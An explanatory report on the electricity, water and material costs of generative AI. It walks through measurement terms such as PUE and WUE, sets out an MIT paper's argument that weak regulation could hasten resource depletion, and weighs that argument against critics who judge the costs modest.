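# The environmental costs of generative AI and the argument that weak oversight could deplete natural resources

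## How generative AI uses electricity, water and materials

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text, images, video or computer code on request. It runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and many also evaporate water to stay cool. Making the computers takes metals, energy and more water. People disagree about how much of these resources generative AI uses, whether anyone measures that use properly, and whether weak oversight could let it deplete shared supplies. Much of the disagreement is about numbers, which are easy to misread without knowing the terms.

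A watt measures the rate at which a device uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) measures the amount it uses. A 100-watt television uses 100 Wh in an hour. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion. A large data centre might draw a steady 100 megawatts (100 million watts), which comes to about 0.88 TWh over a year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) equates that power draw to the demand of 100,000 households.

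### Following one request

When someone types a question into Google's Gemini assistant, the text travels over the internet to the edge of Google's network and then to a data centre, where software assigns it to a machine. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe this machine and measure how much electricity it uses. It has a host tray, which holds ordinary processors and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators. Accelerators are chips that do the enormous number of parallel calculations a model needs, and the most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. They first process the whole question, then generate the answer a word or part of a word at a time. The answer returns to the user by the same route.

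For the median text prompt in May 2025, the accelerators used 58% of the electricity and the host processors and memory used 25%. Idle machines, which Google keeps on to handle surges in use or breakdowns, used another 10%. The last 8% was overhead, mainly cooling and losses in power conversion.

The idle share may well be higher elsewhere. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which models national demand for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that servers answering users will run at only about 20% of their computing capability in 2030. On those assumptions, a server that draws 10 kilowatts at full power and works a fifth of the time would average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 kilowatts, and would use 44% of its electricity while idle. This isn't quite the quantity Google measured,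 because the Berkeley group's utilisation figure is an average that includes partly busy periods. The group also says that almost no verifiable data exist on how busy these servers are.

Seen from the level of the whole building, servers take around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI* (2025). Storage takes about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling varies most, from about 7% in the efficient halls of the largest technology companies to over 30% in small corporate ones. The industry sums up this overhead in a ratio, power usage effectiveness:

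PUE = total energy the data centre uses ÷ energy its computing equipment uses

A data centre that uses 12 million kWh in a year, 10 million of them in its computing equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. A data centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Google reports an average of 1.09 for its own sites. Smith and colleagues estimate 1.45 for all American data centres in 2024, and 1.145 for those that serve AI equipment. A data centre can have a low PUE and still waste electricity, because idle servers count as computing equipment.

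### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the removal of that heat into two stages. First, air or liquid carries it away from the chips, which uses up no water. Then the building has to get rid of it, which many operators do by evaporating water. In a cooling tower, part of the warm water evaporates and takes heat with it, while the rest recirculates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so after three to ten cycles the operator has to discharge it and add fresh water. The fresh water has to be clean, often of drinking quality, because dirty water clogs pipes and breeds bacteria.

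There are alternatives. Some data centres blow outside air through the building and evaporate water only when the weather is too hot or too dry. Others use dry coolers, which evaporate nothing on site but usually need more electricity. The measure of on-site water is water usage effectiveness:

WUE = litres of water consumed on site ÷ kWh the computing equipment uses

If the data centre in the earlier example evaporates 5 million litres in the year, its WUE is 5 million ÷ 10 million, or 0.5 litres per kWh. Real values vary widely. A brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), cites a modelled US average of 0.36 litres per kWh for 2023 and a separate estimate of about 1.8 for AI data centres.

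Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains, and water consumption is the part the user doesn't return to the source, usually because it has evaporated. According to the averages Li and colleagues use, American power plants withdraw about 43.8 litres for each kWh they generate, consume about 3.1 and return the rest. Data centres return a much smaller share. Cooley and Shimabuku found that a typical large one consumes 74% of the water it withdraws, compared with about 12% for American public water supplies as a whole. They also criticise published figures for "water use" that don't specify which of the two they mean, as is often the case. This is a serious omission because power plants withdraw about 14 times as much water as they consume.

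Those power plants matter because a data centre also uses water indirectly. Direct use happens on site. Indirect use happens at the plants that generate its electricity and the factories that make its chips. Leaving the factories aside for a moment, Li and colleagues add up the water like this:

water consumed = computing energy × (WUE + PUE × litres consumed per kWh generated)

PUE appears only in the second term because the power plant supplies the whole building, including its cooling, whereas WUE already refers to the computing equipment alone. With the round numbers above and the American average for generation, the total is 10 million × (0.5 + 1.2 × 3.1), or 42.2 million litres. Of this, 5 million litres evaporate at the data centre and 37.2 million, over seven times as much, evaporate at power plants that may be in another county or river basin. In the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku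 reviewed, indirect consumption was between 2.4 and 12 times direct consumption. The ratio depends heavily on the grid, since solar panels and wind turbines need very little water.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the resources that went into Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models. The Texas cluster that trained the models circulates its cooling water in a closed loop and evaporates none. The paper still estimates that the project consumed nearly 16 million litres of water, almost all of it in electricity generation.

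### Training, use and manufacture

Training produces a model by fitting it to data, and developers do it once for each version. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. One inference uses far less electricity than a training run, but a popular model performs billions of them. Smith and colleagues attribute about 35% of the power that American AI servers drew in 2024 to training, and expect that share to fall to roughly 20% by 2030 as use grows.

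Training and inference partly overlap. In reinforcement learning, one stage of modern training, the model writes huge numbers of attempted answers and the training software adjusts it towards the good ones. Morrison and colleagues found that most of the energy in this stage went into writing the attempts, which is physically the same work as inference.

Training and inference both cause operating impacts. Hardware and buildings also have an embodied impact, meaning the resources and emissions that went into making them. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, a literature review by Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), includes hardware manufacture, data-centre construction and decommissioning in AI's life cycle, alongside training and use. A server's life cycle starts with mining. Refiners turn the ore into usable metal, and a chip factory processes silicon wafers using a great deal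 of energy and ultrapure water. Assemblers build the chips into servers, which work for perhaps five years before the owner resells, recycles or scraps them.

To charge some of that to a particular job, analysts spread it over the machine's working life:

embodied share of a job = total embodied impact × (time the job occupies the machine ÷ machine's service life)

If making a server takes 10,000 litres of water and the server lasts five years, a job that occupies it for one year accounts for 2,000 litres. If the owner scraps it after four years, the same job accounts for 2,500. The right lifetime to assume is uncertain. Smith and colleagues assume five years and test four, while Morrison and colleagues use four. A larger problem is that GPU makers do not publish the environmental impact of their chips, so every figure for AI's embodied impact rests on a rough estimate.

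The embodied share of emissions, which comes from making the hardware, also depends on how electricity is accounted for. Manufacturing made up about 4% of the carbon emissions that Morrison and colleagues counted. The comparable share for Google's median prompt was around 30%, including the company's small direct emissions. The share is higher partly because Elsworth and colleagues subtract emissions to reflect Google's purchases of clean power. This leaves 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, against 332 for the Texas cluster, so the hardware accounts for a larger share of the total.

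### Comparing two figures

Two figures for "the energy AI uses" may measure different things. One detail to check is the functional unit, which is the piece of work that the energy figure covers. It might be one short answer or an agentic task, which is a job that a user delegates to a model and that takes many model calls and the use of tools, such as a web browser, to finish. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) puts the energy use of video generation, long reasoning and agentic tasks at up to hundreds or thousands of times that of a simple text query. An "average AI request" that combines all of these is therefore a poor guide to the energy any one of them uses.

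Elsworth and colleagues use the median to represent a typical prompt because a small number of very heavy prompts would pull up the mean. That's reasonable for describing an ordinary user's question, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts gives a total that is too low.

Estimates also depend on the measurement boundary, the list of what they count. Elsworth and colleagues measured the same prompt in two ways. It took 0.24 Wh when they included accelerators, host processors, idle machines and overhead, but 0.10 Wh when they counted only accelerators at the most efficient tenth of data centres. Accelerators across the whole fleet averaged 0.14 Wh, so the narrower boundary explains most of the gap and the choice of sites explains the rest. Even the wider boundary excludes the user's device, the internet outside Google's network and all training.

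Their water figure, 0.26 millilitres, has a boundary too: it covers cooling at the data centre and nothing at power plants. At the American average of 3.1 litres per kWh, generating 0.24 Wh would consume about another 0.74 millilitres, which brings the total to roughly four times the published number. (This is only a rough guide, as Google's data centres are not all in the United States.)

Training figures have the same weakness, because developers who report anything usually report only the final run. For Olmo 3, experiments, failed runs and trial settings took 82% of the computing time. Morrison and colleagues estimate that counting only the final runs would have understated the impact by a factor of about five.

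Most national and global statistics cover all data centres, so they combine AI with other uses such as video streaming, file storage, email and card payments. AI is a growing part of that total. The IEA estimates that electricity use rose 17% in 2025 across all data centres and 50% in those that focus on AI. In the central case of Smith and colleagues, AI servers use 55% of American data-centre electricity in 2030. That figure excludes the cooling those servers need, so AI's full share would be higher.

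It is hard to separate AI's electricity use from that of other computing. Rottenberg and colleagues, drawing on the IEA, point out that AI and other tasks are increasingly difficult to tell apart, that data on individual workloads are scarce, and that analysts define AI differently. Most definitions also include more than generative AI, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A total for all data centres is therefore best read as an upper limit on the electricity that generative AI uses in them.

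### What "depletion" means for ore, rivers and air

The claim that AI could deplete natural resources bundles together things that run out in different ways.

Metal ore is finite, and new ore forms too slowly to replace what people mine. Recycling can keep the metal in use. Whether AI depletes the supply depends on how much metal its hardware requires relative to what remains in the ground, and on how much recyclers recover from old servers.

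A river is a flow, which rain and snow renew. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower falls again somewhere, but people and wildlife downstream go without it for now. Whether a flow is depleted therefore depends on place and season. A volume of water that is trivial nationally can be serious in one dry basin in August, and Cooley and Shimabuku note that data centres draw the most water on the hottest days. Groundwater is harder to classify because rain refills an aquifer, but sometimes so slowly that a town pumping hard is in effect using up a stock.

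The atmosphere is a sink, meaning it absorbs waste. Burning gas for electricity adds carbon dioxide, which accumulates and warms the climate. This doesn't use up the air, but it reduces the amount people can still emit before a given level of warming. The location of the emissions hardly matters, since a tonne of carbon dioxide from Texas has the same effect as a tonne from Ireland. A gas-fired power plant that supplies a data centre can draw on a stock, a flow and a sink at once, by burning a finite fuel, evaporating river water and releasing carbon dioxide.

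## The argument that AI's growth has outrun oversight

Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024), in *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*, argue that generative AI is growing faster than governments can regulate it or anyone can measure its harms, and that this could speed up the depletion of natural resources. All eight worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in fields ranging from computing hardware to power grids and materials. MIT had given 27 teams seed money to write about generative AI's effects on society, according to the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Considering the Environmental Impacts of Generative AI to Spark Responsible Development* (2024). The paper bases its argument on other people's data.

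Bashir and colleagues don't set their reasoning out in steps, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Four things drive generative AI's growth: the benefits people expect from it, the concentration of AI in a few large companies, limited regulatory oversight, and more efficient computing.
2. The people who make decisions about AI count its expected benefits and leave out many of its environmental and social costs.
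3. Costs that nobody counts don't hold anyone back, so AI spreads to uses that may not be worth what they cost.
4. Greater efficiency doesn't hold growth back either, because cheaper computing leads people to use more of it.
5. More computing takes more electricity, water and materials, and builders can't add sustainable data centres fast enough to keep up.

They conclude that generative AI, on its current course, risks a larger carbon footprint and faster depletion of natural resources. They argue that efficiency alone won't fix this, and that society needs a way to weigh the uses of AI against their full costs and to encourage or require developers to act on the result.

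### The four drivers

Expected benefits that may never arrive can drive generative AI's growth. A chat window that answers any question at once makes the technology look limitless, and companies invest before anyone has shown that the gains are real. In the worst case, Bashir and colleagues write, the hope of these gains becomes a reason not to regulate, even where the benefit is small compared with the environmental damage. Some uses could do net harm, for instance by delaying the closure of fossil-fuel power plants.

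Better models have needed bigger computer systems, which only a few companies can afford. In the third quarter of 2023, Microsoft and Meta each bought 150,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Amazon and Google each bought 50,000. Bashir and colleagues concede that this concentration has advantages, since a few large firms may run their machines more efficiently and are easier to audit, but they also think it makes effective incentives harder to design.

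Efficiency is on the list because cheaper computation let developers build much larger models and offer them to the public. Bashir and colleagues cite the rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain leads to extra use, and the Jevons paradox, in which the rebound is so large that total resource use rises. Their own figures only partly fit this explanation, because data-centre capacity grew sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while energy use rose just 6%. The steep increase in energy use came later.

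### What the paper found missing from the law

Critics complained in 2024 that governments had begun to ask for information but had set no limits. The European Union's AI Act, which is mainly a product-safety law, called for transparent accounting of AI systems' emissions but did not explicitly call for limits on them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international framework for reporting emissions, worked poorly for the technology sector, and Bashir and colleagues cite research that found substantial underreporting by technology companies. Regulators paid even less attention to water. In the United States, the CHIPS Act promoted semiconductor manufacturing but addressed the industry's environmental responsibilities only indirectly.

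US regulators and lawmakers had taken some steps toward oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission had just adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose material climate risks and some of their emissions, and Senator Ed Markey had proposed a bill on AI's environmental footprint. All of this describes March 2024 and is not a guide to current law.

Even if the description was right, it doesn't follow that weak oversight caused the growth. Bashir and colleagues claim only that the four drivers together "may explain" it, and they don't compare countries with stricter and looser rules. Showing that nobody counts the environmental damage also doesn't show that the damage is large. AI companies already pay for their electricity, water and chips, which restrains them to some extent. They may not pay for damage to other people, such as warming from a gas plant's emissions or the loss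 of river water downstream. If that damage is small next to AI's benefits, counting it would change very little. The argument therefore depends on the damage being large, but the paper contains no estimate of it.

### How the evaluation would work

As a remedy, Bashir and colleagues propose a benefit–cost evaluation that compares what an AI application achieves with its environmental and social harms. They model it on life cycle assessment, a standard method for adding up a product's impacts from raw material extraction to disposal.

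Analysts would first set the scope of the evaluation by deciding who it is for, which impacts to measure and what functional unit to use. For generative AI, the unit might be the result of one query, and the analysts would then work out how much computing that result requires. They would also set limits in time and place. Bashir and colleagues recommend short periods with frequent revisions because models change so quickly, and they would begin in places where data already exist.

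The hardest boundary to draw is around which kinds of effect to include. The candidates are the computing itself, the immediate effect of the application, and wider changes in the economy. For the wider changes, analysts have to work out what the AI displaced and what changes because of it. For example, if a data centre's demand leads a utility to build a gas-fired plant, analysts need to count the new plant's emissions, because the grid's average would be misleading.

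Baselines and scenarios come next. A baseline describes how people did the job before generative AI, and it has to separate what generative AI adds from what older kinds of machine learning could already do. Scenarios then vary the model, the hardware or the task. Bashir and colleagues consider baselines the greatest methodological need. Earlier studies of digital technology tended to overestimate savings by scaling up from a few examples, such as working from home. To guard against this, Bashir and colleagues suggest borrowing tests from carbon markets, including whether a saving would have happened anyway. They also suggest using baselines to define thresholds at which AI has a clear benefit in a given field.

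Finally, analysts record the actual quantities in a data inventory. It would list training and inference separately and include experiments, data storage and hardware manufacture. The data and methods would need to be open enough for outsiders to audit.

### An ordinary search against SearchAId

One of the paper's examples compares an ordinary Google search with a query to SearchAId, an imaginary next-generation AI model. The functional unit is the result of a single search. The ordinary search, which is the baseline, runs on servers with conventional processors, while SearchAId runs on a cluster of GPUs.

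For both SearchAId and the search engine, the analysts add up the electricity and water used and the carbon emitted to answer the query. They then add a share of the impact of developing each system, through training and tuning for SearchAId and indexing for the search engine. They also add a share of the impact of making and disposing of the hardware and buildings used for computing.

Analysts can include the benefits in the comparison either by fixing the number of queries and comparing the quality of the answers, or by fixing the quality and counting the queries needed to reach it. This choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a SearchAId answer takes five units of electricity and an ordinary search takes one. SearchAId uses five times as much per query. But if a user would need eight ordinary searches to learn the same thing, SearchAId uses less electricity,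 five units instead of eight. Judging quality would take experts, benchmark tests or a record of what users do after they get their results.

The evaluation would also consider effects on society, including job losses, competition for electricity and the land that data centres occupy. Bashir and colleagues give no figures for any of this, so the example is a plan for a comparison and doesn't show which kind of search is better.

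Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, have since turned the computing side into a formula. In words, it is:

cost per answer = running cost + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ answers over the model's lifetime

The last term makes a model's lifespan important. If experiments and training take 10 million kWh and the model gives 100 billion answers before its owner retires it, each answer accounts for 0.1 Wh of that energy. If the owner replaces it after 20 billion answers, each accounts for 0.5 Wh. Zewe (2025), in *Explained*, reports Bashir's related view that companies release new models so often that the energy spent training the old ones goes to waste.

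### Who is supposed to do what

Bashir and colleagues give seven groups a part in building the evaluation:

| Group | What they ask of it |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | Help create industry standards for sustainability and transparency |
| Policymakers and legal experts | Require transparency, set reporting standards and design incentives that don't backfire |
| AI developers and engineers | Explain what the tools can do, help to define the metrics and keep improving efficiency |
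| Energy and supply-chain sectors | Provide proper baselines, including how clean the grid is, and improve power infrastructure as computing expands |
| Economists | Watch for signs of a bubble and for disruption to jobs |
| Social scientists | Study the social benefits and costs, including how people use and accept AI |
| Civil society groups | Carry out independent evaluations and speak up for affected people, especially outside wealthy countries |

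Nobody on the list is responsible for deciding what happens to an application that fails the evaluation. Bashir and colleagues say a complete framework is beyond the scope of their paper, but they are clear that voluntary action by companies doesn't remove the need for regulation.

### How much the paper claims

Bashir and colleagues describe AI's growth in dramatic terms ("unfettered", a "gold rush"), but their claim about depletion is cautious. They list depletion among potential consequences in the abstract, and write in another passage that computing's use of energy, water and materials "can lead to" it. They don't name a resource that is running out, estimate how much of it is left or say when it might be gone. They also don't distinguish finite ores from rivers that refill. Citing the paper as evidence that AI is exhausting a particular resource is therefore a misreading.

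They also think precise estimates of generative AI's environmental impact may be impossible without new transparency rules. Published estimates of data centres' electricity use in 2018 ranged from about 200 TWh to more than 900 TWh.

They call an outright halt to AI "impractical" and cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. They want development to be slower and more deliberate.

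### What Bashir, Olivetti and Delimitrou said later

Bashir, the lead author, became more definite about fossil fuels in 2025, when he told Zewe that companies were building data centres so fast that most of their electricity would have to come from fossil-fuel plants. In an interview that October, the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Consequences and Benefits of Gen-AI on Climate and Where We're Headed* (2025), he said that the world was not adequately prepared for AI's expansion. If companies spread construction over more than two or three years, he argued, they could match more of it with renewable power. This argument criticises the pace of construction itself, though it stops well short of calling for a halt.

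Bashir was also sceptical about generative AI's benefits. Better weather forecasts and electricity grid management are common examples of what AI can do for the climate, but he pointed out that many such applications use older kinds of AI. He called generative AI's benefits "more hypothetical".

Bashir told Zewe that users see no information about the impact of their requests and so have little incentive to cut back. In October, he said it is also unclear what companies would gain by moving work from a high-carbon grid in Poland or Tennessee to a cleaner one in Quebec. Elsa Olivetti, the paper's senior author, told Zewe that researchers' ability to measure the trade-offs had not kept up with the technology's rapid improvement. In a set of slides, Olivetti (2025) questioned whether the industry can or should keep assuming that power will be unlimited and reliable.

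In *The Cloud Next Door*, Ngata, Bashir and colleagues (2025) looked for some of the uncounted costs of data centres in Northern Virginia, which has more than 450 of them. They interviewed residents, planners and engineers, and measured noise with a phone app, recording 28.0 decibels in a neighbourhood 200 feet from a data centre and 22.3 in one two miles away. They also cite data showing that data centres employed less than 0.5% of the local workforce, and a forecast that the centres' growth would add $37 to monthly household electricity bills by 2040. If the forecast is right, people who gain little from the data centres will help pay for them. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

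The noise readings are weak evidence. dos Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, objects that they are averages referenced to an eight-hour working day and that the study doesn't report how long each measurement lasted. A 15-minute reading would come out about 15 decibels too low, so the difference between the two neighbourhoods means little unless both readings took the same time. dos Santos Filho also argues that results from Virginia don't carry over to a country like Brazil, where renewable sources supplied 86.8% of electricity in 2025. That's fair, and, as dos Santos Filho says, the same caution applies to reassuring results from elsewhere. This argument weakens sweeping claims about data centres more than it weakens the original proposal, since Bashir and colleagues wanted evaluations to account for location.

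Christina Delimitrou, another of the original eight, has made a remark that is harder to reconcile with the argument. Zewe (2026), in *Using AI to mitigate the growing environmental threat of data centers*, quotes her as saying that if engineers could remove the "bloating" in data-centre software without harming performance, "then we won't need to build as many new data centers". The 2024 paper argued that a narrow focus on efficiency can make the problem worse by encouraging growth. Both could be true if the total number of data centres still rises, but by less than it would have without the efficiency gains. But if most of the saving remains after this growth, efficiency is a much better remedy than the paper allowed.

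### Others who see a governance gap

Several later works support the premise that environmental costs go uncounted, though they do not establish that the uncounted costs are large. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review, found that more than 84% of commercial large models released since 2022 came with no information on energy or carbon emissions. Bahi and colleagues conclude that measurement, disclosure and regulation all lag behind deployment, and that evidence on agentic tasks is especially thin. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports that research on AI's environmental effects is markedly positive in tone and has neglected effects on whole systems.

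The claim that oversight is weak also has support. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counted 36 government frameworks on AI's environmental impact, six of which had any legal force. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act's environmental transparency provisions for a loophole around inference, and *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) objects that the act doesn't address environmental harm from how people apply AI.

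Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the German Informatics Society. They blame the harm on concentrated power, limited governance, market pressure and opacity, and say the rebound effect amplifies it. Their remedy is much tougher than the MIT proposal. Companies would have to complete a life cycle and risk assessment, weighing social benefits against environmental harm, before releasing a model, deploying it on a large scale or expanding major infrastructure. Independent checks would replace self-reporting. They rely on a literature review and six interviews, and acknowledge that corporate secrecy and rapid change prevent precise estimates of the harm.

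### Can anyone evaluate a general-purpose model?

All these proposals are hard to apply to AI models because one model can have many uses. A search engine has a fairly clear job, but the same AI model might help a doctor and write advertising copy, and there is no obviously correct way to divide the single large cost of training between them. The formula from Fernandez and colleagues spreads that cost evenly over all the answers, which is simple but gives a joke the same share as a diagnosis. Many of the effects are also hard to price. Counting the litres a data centre evaporates is possible, but putting a value on a better school essay or the spread of false information is much harder.

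Şimşek's working paper *Information is Physical* discusses a scheme by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in which regulators would rate AI applications as high, medium or low in social usefulness and cap their energy use accordingly. Medicine and transport would typically rank high, and entertainment and marketing low. Hacker concedes that such rankings are contestable, but argues that a society in a climate emergency has to decide how much energy to devote to each use. Regulators would still need to know what people were using a general-purpose model for.

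It would be easier to evaluate only the environmental effects of individual AI projects. *Responding to the climate impact of generative AI* (Zewe, 2025) describes the Net Climate Impact Score, which weighs a project's environmental harms against its possible environmental benefits. Jennifer Turliuk and her collaborators designed it for policymakers, scientists and businesses. The score leaves out most of what people want from AI, so it isn't enough to judge whether a project is worthwhile overall.

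Bashir and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that a perfect framework may never emerge and that money is a poor measure of many wider effects, but they argue that even partial steps would bring transparency and give people something concrete to debate. This is a good argument for collecting and publishing the data, but a weaker one for the full benefit–cost evaluation, because a government could get much the same transparency by making companies disclose their electricity and water use, without trying to value AI's uses.

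People who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether AI is spreading to uses that don't justify their environmental harm, because that is partly a question of values. Evidence can test the argument's other premises. Researchers can measure how much electricity and water AI uses and how much of that use published figures omit. They can track total consumption to see whether efficiency gains slow its growth, and find out which fuels power new data centres. They can also test the warning about depletion if they name a specific ore, river or aquifer and measure how much AI takes from it. If weak oversight is part of the cause, resource use should grow more slowly where governments have imposed binding rules.

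## The argument that the costs are modest and manageable

Bashir and colleagues' argument depends on the uncounted damage being large. Some people who know the data well think it is small, or at least no worse than the damage other industries do. They argue that AI uses a small share of national electricity and water, that earlier forecasts of runaway computing demand were wrong, that prices and planning rules already apply to data centres, and that AI can save resources elsewhere. Not all of them would accept all four claims. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, two energy analysts who did much of the underlying research, are openly agnostic about the last.

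### A small share of electricity and water

All the world's computing equipment, from phones to servers, used about 6% of global electricity in 2024, and data centres alone used about 1.5%, as Koomey reports in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026). Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, cite an IEA estimate that AI servers used about 15% of data-centre electricity that year, which comes to a little over 0.2% of global electricity use.

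American electricity use was flat from 2018 to 2023, then grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, and data centres caused only some of that growth. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) calls explosive growth a local phenomenon. Only one of four utility areas in Ohio had seen significant growth in recent years.

In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) combined the Electric Power Research Institute's highest projection for data centres with a scenario in which Americans switch quickly to electric cars, heating and industrial equipment. Data centres made up only 25% of the growth in electricity demand between 2020 and 2030, and about 8% of total use in 2030. (A summary on Koomey's website mistakenly gives the first figure as 25% of all demand.) Data centres would make up more of the growth if Americans switched more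 slowly than the scenario assumes.

Nvidia, which sells AI chips, paid for that report, and Koomey acknowledges funding for other projects from AMD, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon funded two of Koomey's recent papers on water. One counted the data centres that cool with reclaimed wastewater, the other compared operators' water usage effectiveness (WUE), and Amazon ranked best in both. Outsiders can check the figures, which come from public sources, but a company has an obvious reason to fund a comparison in which it expects to do well.

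Andy Masley makes the best-known argument about water in *The AI water issue is fake*. He runs an organisation in Washington, D.C., that is part of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Masley calculates that American data centres consumed 760 to 950 million litres of water a day in 2023, including water evaporated at power plants, or about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption. Only about 190 million litres of that evaporated at the data centres themselves. He estimates that AI used 20% of data-centre electricity and assumes it used the same share of the water. On that basis, cooling for AI took 0.008% of the national total, or 0.04% with the power plants included. If AI's energy use grows tenfold by 2030, as predicted in one forecast he cites, these figures would rise to 0.08% and 0.4%.

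Masley thinks data centres' water use should be compared with that of other industries. Arizona's data centres were expected to use about 3.4 billion litres in 2025, while golf courses in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, use about 110 billion litres a year. He estimates that the data centres bring in 50 times as much tax per litre. Masley rejects the objection that a desert should have neither, because a desert city needs some industry to tax, and data centres give it more revenue for its water than most, though few jobs. That is a good reason to prefer a data centre to a business that uses more water, but a weaker reason to add one without replacing anything. Masley accepts that extra demand in dry regions is a fair concern.

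Alarming water figures are sometimes wrong. Masley found that a book by the journalist Karen Hao had overstated the possible water use of a data centre near Santiago, Chile, by a factor of about a thousand, and Undark (2025) traces the mistake to a confusion over units. Masley also made an error when he compared data centres with the water that American steelmaking consumes. He then added a note saying that his source had probably given steel's water withdrawals rather than its consumption.

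One person's use of generative AI takes very little energy or water. In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), Masley likens a typical prompt to running a microwave for a few seconds, and says a pair of jeans takes about as much water as a million prompts. He estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise an American's water use or emissions by 1%. This looks cautious for water, because he puts an American's water footprint at about 1,600 litres a day, and 1% of that would cover some 16,000 prompts at roughly one millilitre each, including the water used by power plants. Google has an interest in such comparisons, and Gomes (2025), in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, equates the energy used by the company's median prompt to less than nine seconds of television. The IEA calculates that even if simple AI queries replaced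 every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, which is under 1% of what data centres use now.

These comparisons hold for short text questions. Some video and agentic tasks can use a thousand times as much energy, roughly as much as two and a half hours of television.

The bigger problem with national shares is that people draw power and water from local or regional supplies. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* grants that AI adds less electricity demand than electric vehicles or building electrification, but warns that its fast, concentrated growth may still strain grids and raise prices. Koomey's own evidence fits this. In 2023 Georgia Power was forecasting 75% growth in generation within ten years, and flat demand in many other states does not help its customers. Likewise, low water use elsewhere does not help people in a dry river basin.

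### Forecasts that failed

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all digital equipment 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the debate that followed. Huber and Mills had assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week, and concluded that it used about 1,000 kWh a year, though those inputs give 624. Critics, including two researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were.

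Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, found the estimate of the internet's electricity use about eight times too high. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, even including its manufacture. Koomey also noted that national electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year in the decade before 1995 and by 2.1% a year since, which is hard to reconcile with the internet rapidly driving up demand. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. Data centres are a narrower category than the one Huber and Mills had in mind, but the outcome was far below half.

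In that episode, the people raising the alarm had the commercial interest. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which was backed by the coal industry and sponsored part of the work. In *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again*, Koomey suspects today's utilities of promoting high forecasts out of self-interest.

Later forecasts also failed. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* cites a peer-reviewed 2015 article that predicted data centres would use 1,200 TWh by 2020. Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues put the total for 2018 at 205 TWh, and Bashir and colleagues cite their study for the 6% rise since 2010. Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020) explains why energy use rose so little while computing grew about 6.5 times. Operators ran many jobs on one machine, so the number of servers per job fell by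 a factor of five and the world needed only 30% more servers. Each server also did about four times as much work per unit of energy, and average PUE fell by 25%. Together, these changes cut the energy needed for a given amount of computing by about 20% a year.

The US Department of Energy and two private donors funded that study, so commercial interests are less of a concern than in some later work. Google soon cited it, though, in *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever* (Hölzle, 2020), which described it as validating the industry's efforts. The study's model also relies on incomplete data. Mytton and a co-author reviewed 258 published estimates and judged only two research groups' global models credible, one of them Masanet's. The other group estimated 350 to 500 TWh for 2021, above the IEA's 240 to 340 TWh for 2022.

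Much of what kept energy use flat cannot be repeated. Large cloud companies and shared facilities held less than 10% of servers in 2010 and 74% by 2023, as Mytton notes, so most of the move out of inefficient server rooms is over. A site with Google's PUE of 1.09 could save only another 8% by eliminating all its overhead. But chips and software can keep improving for a long time. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold in a year, according to Gomes, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023.

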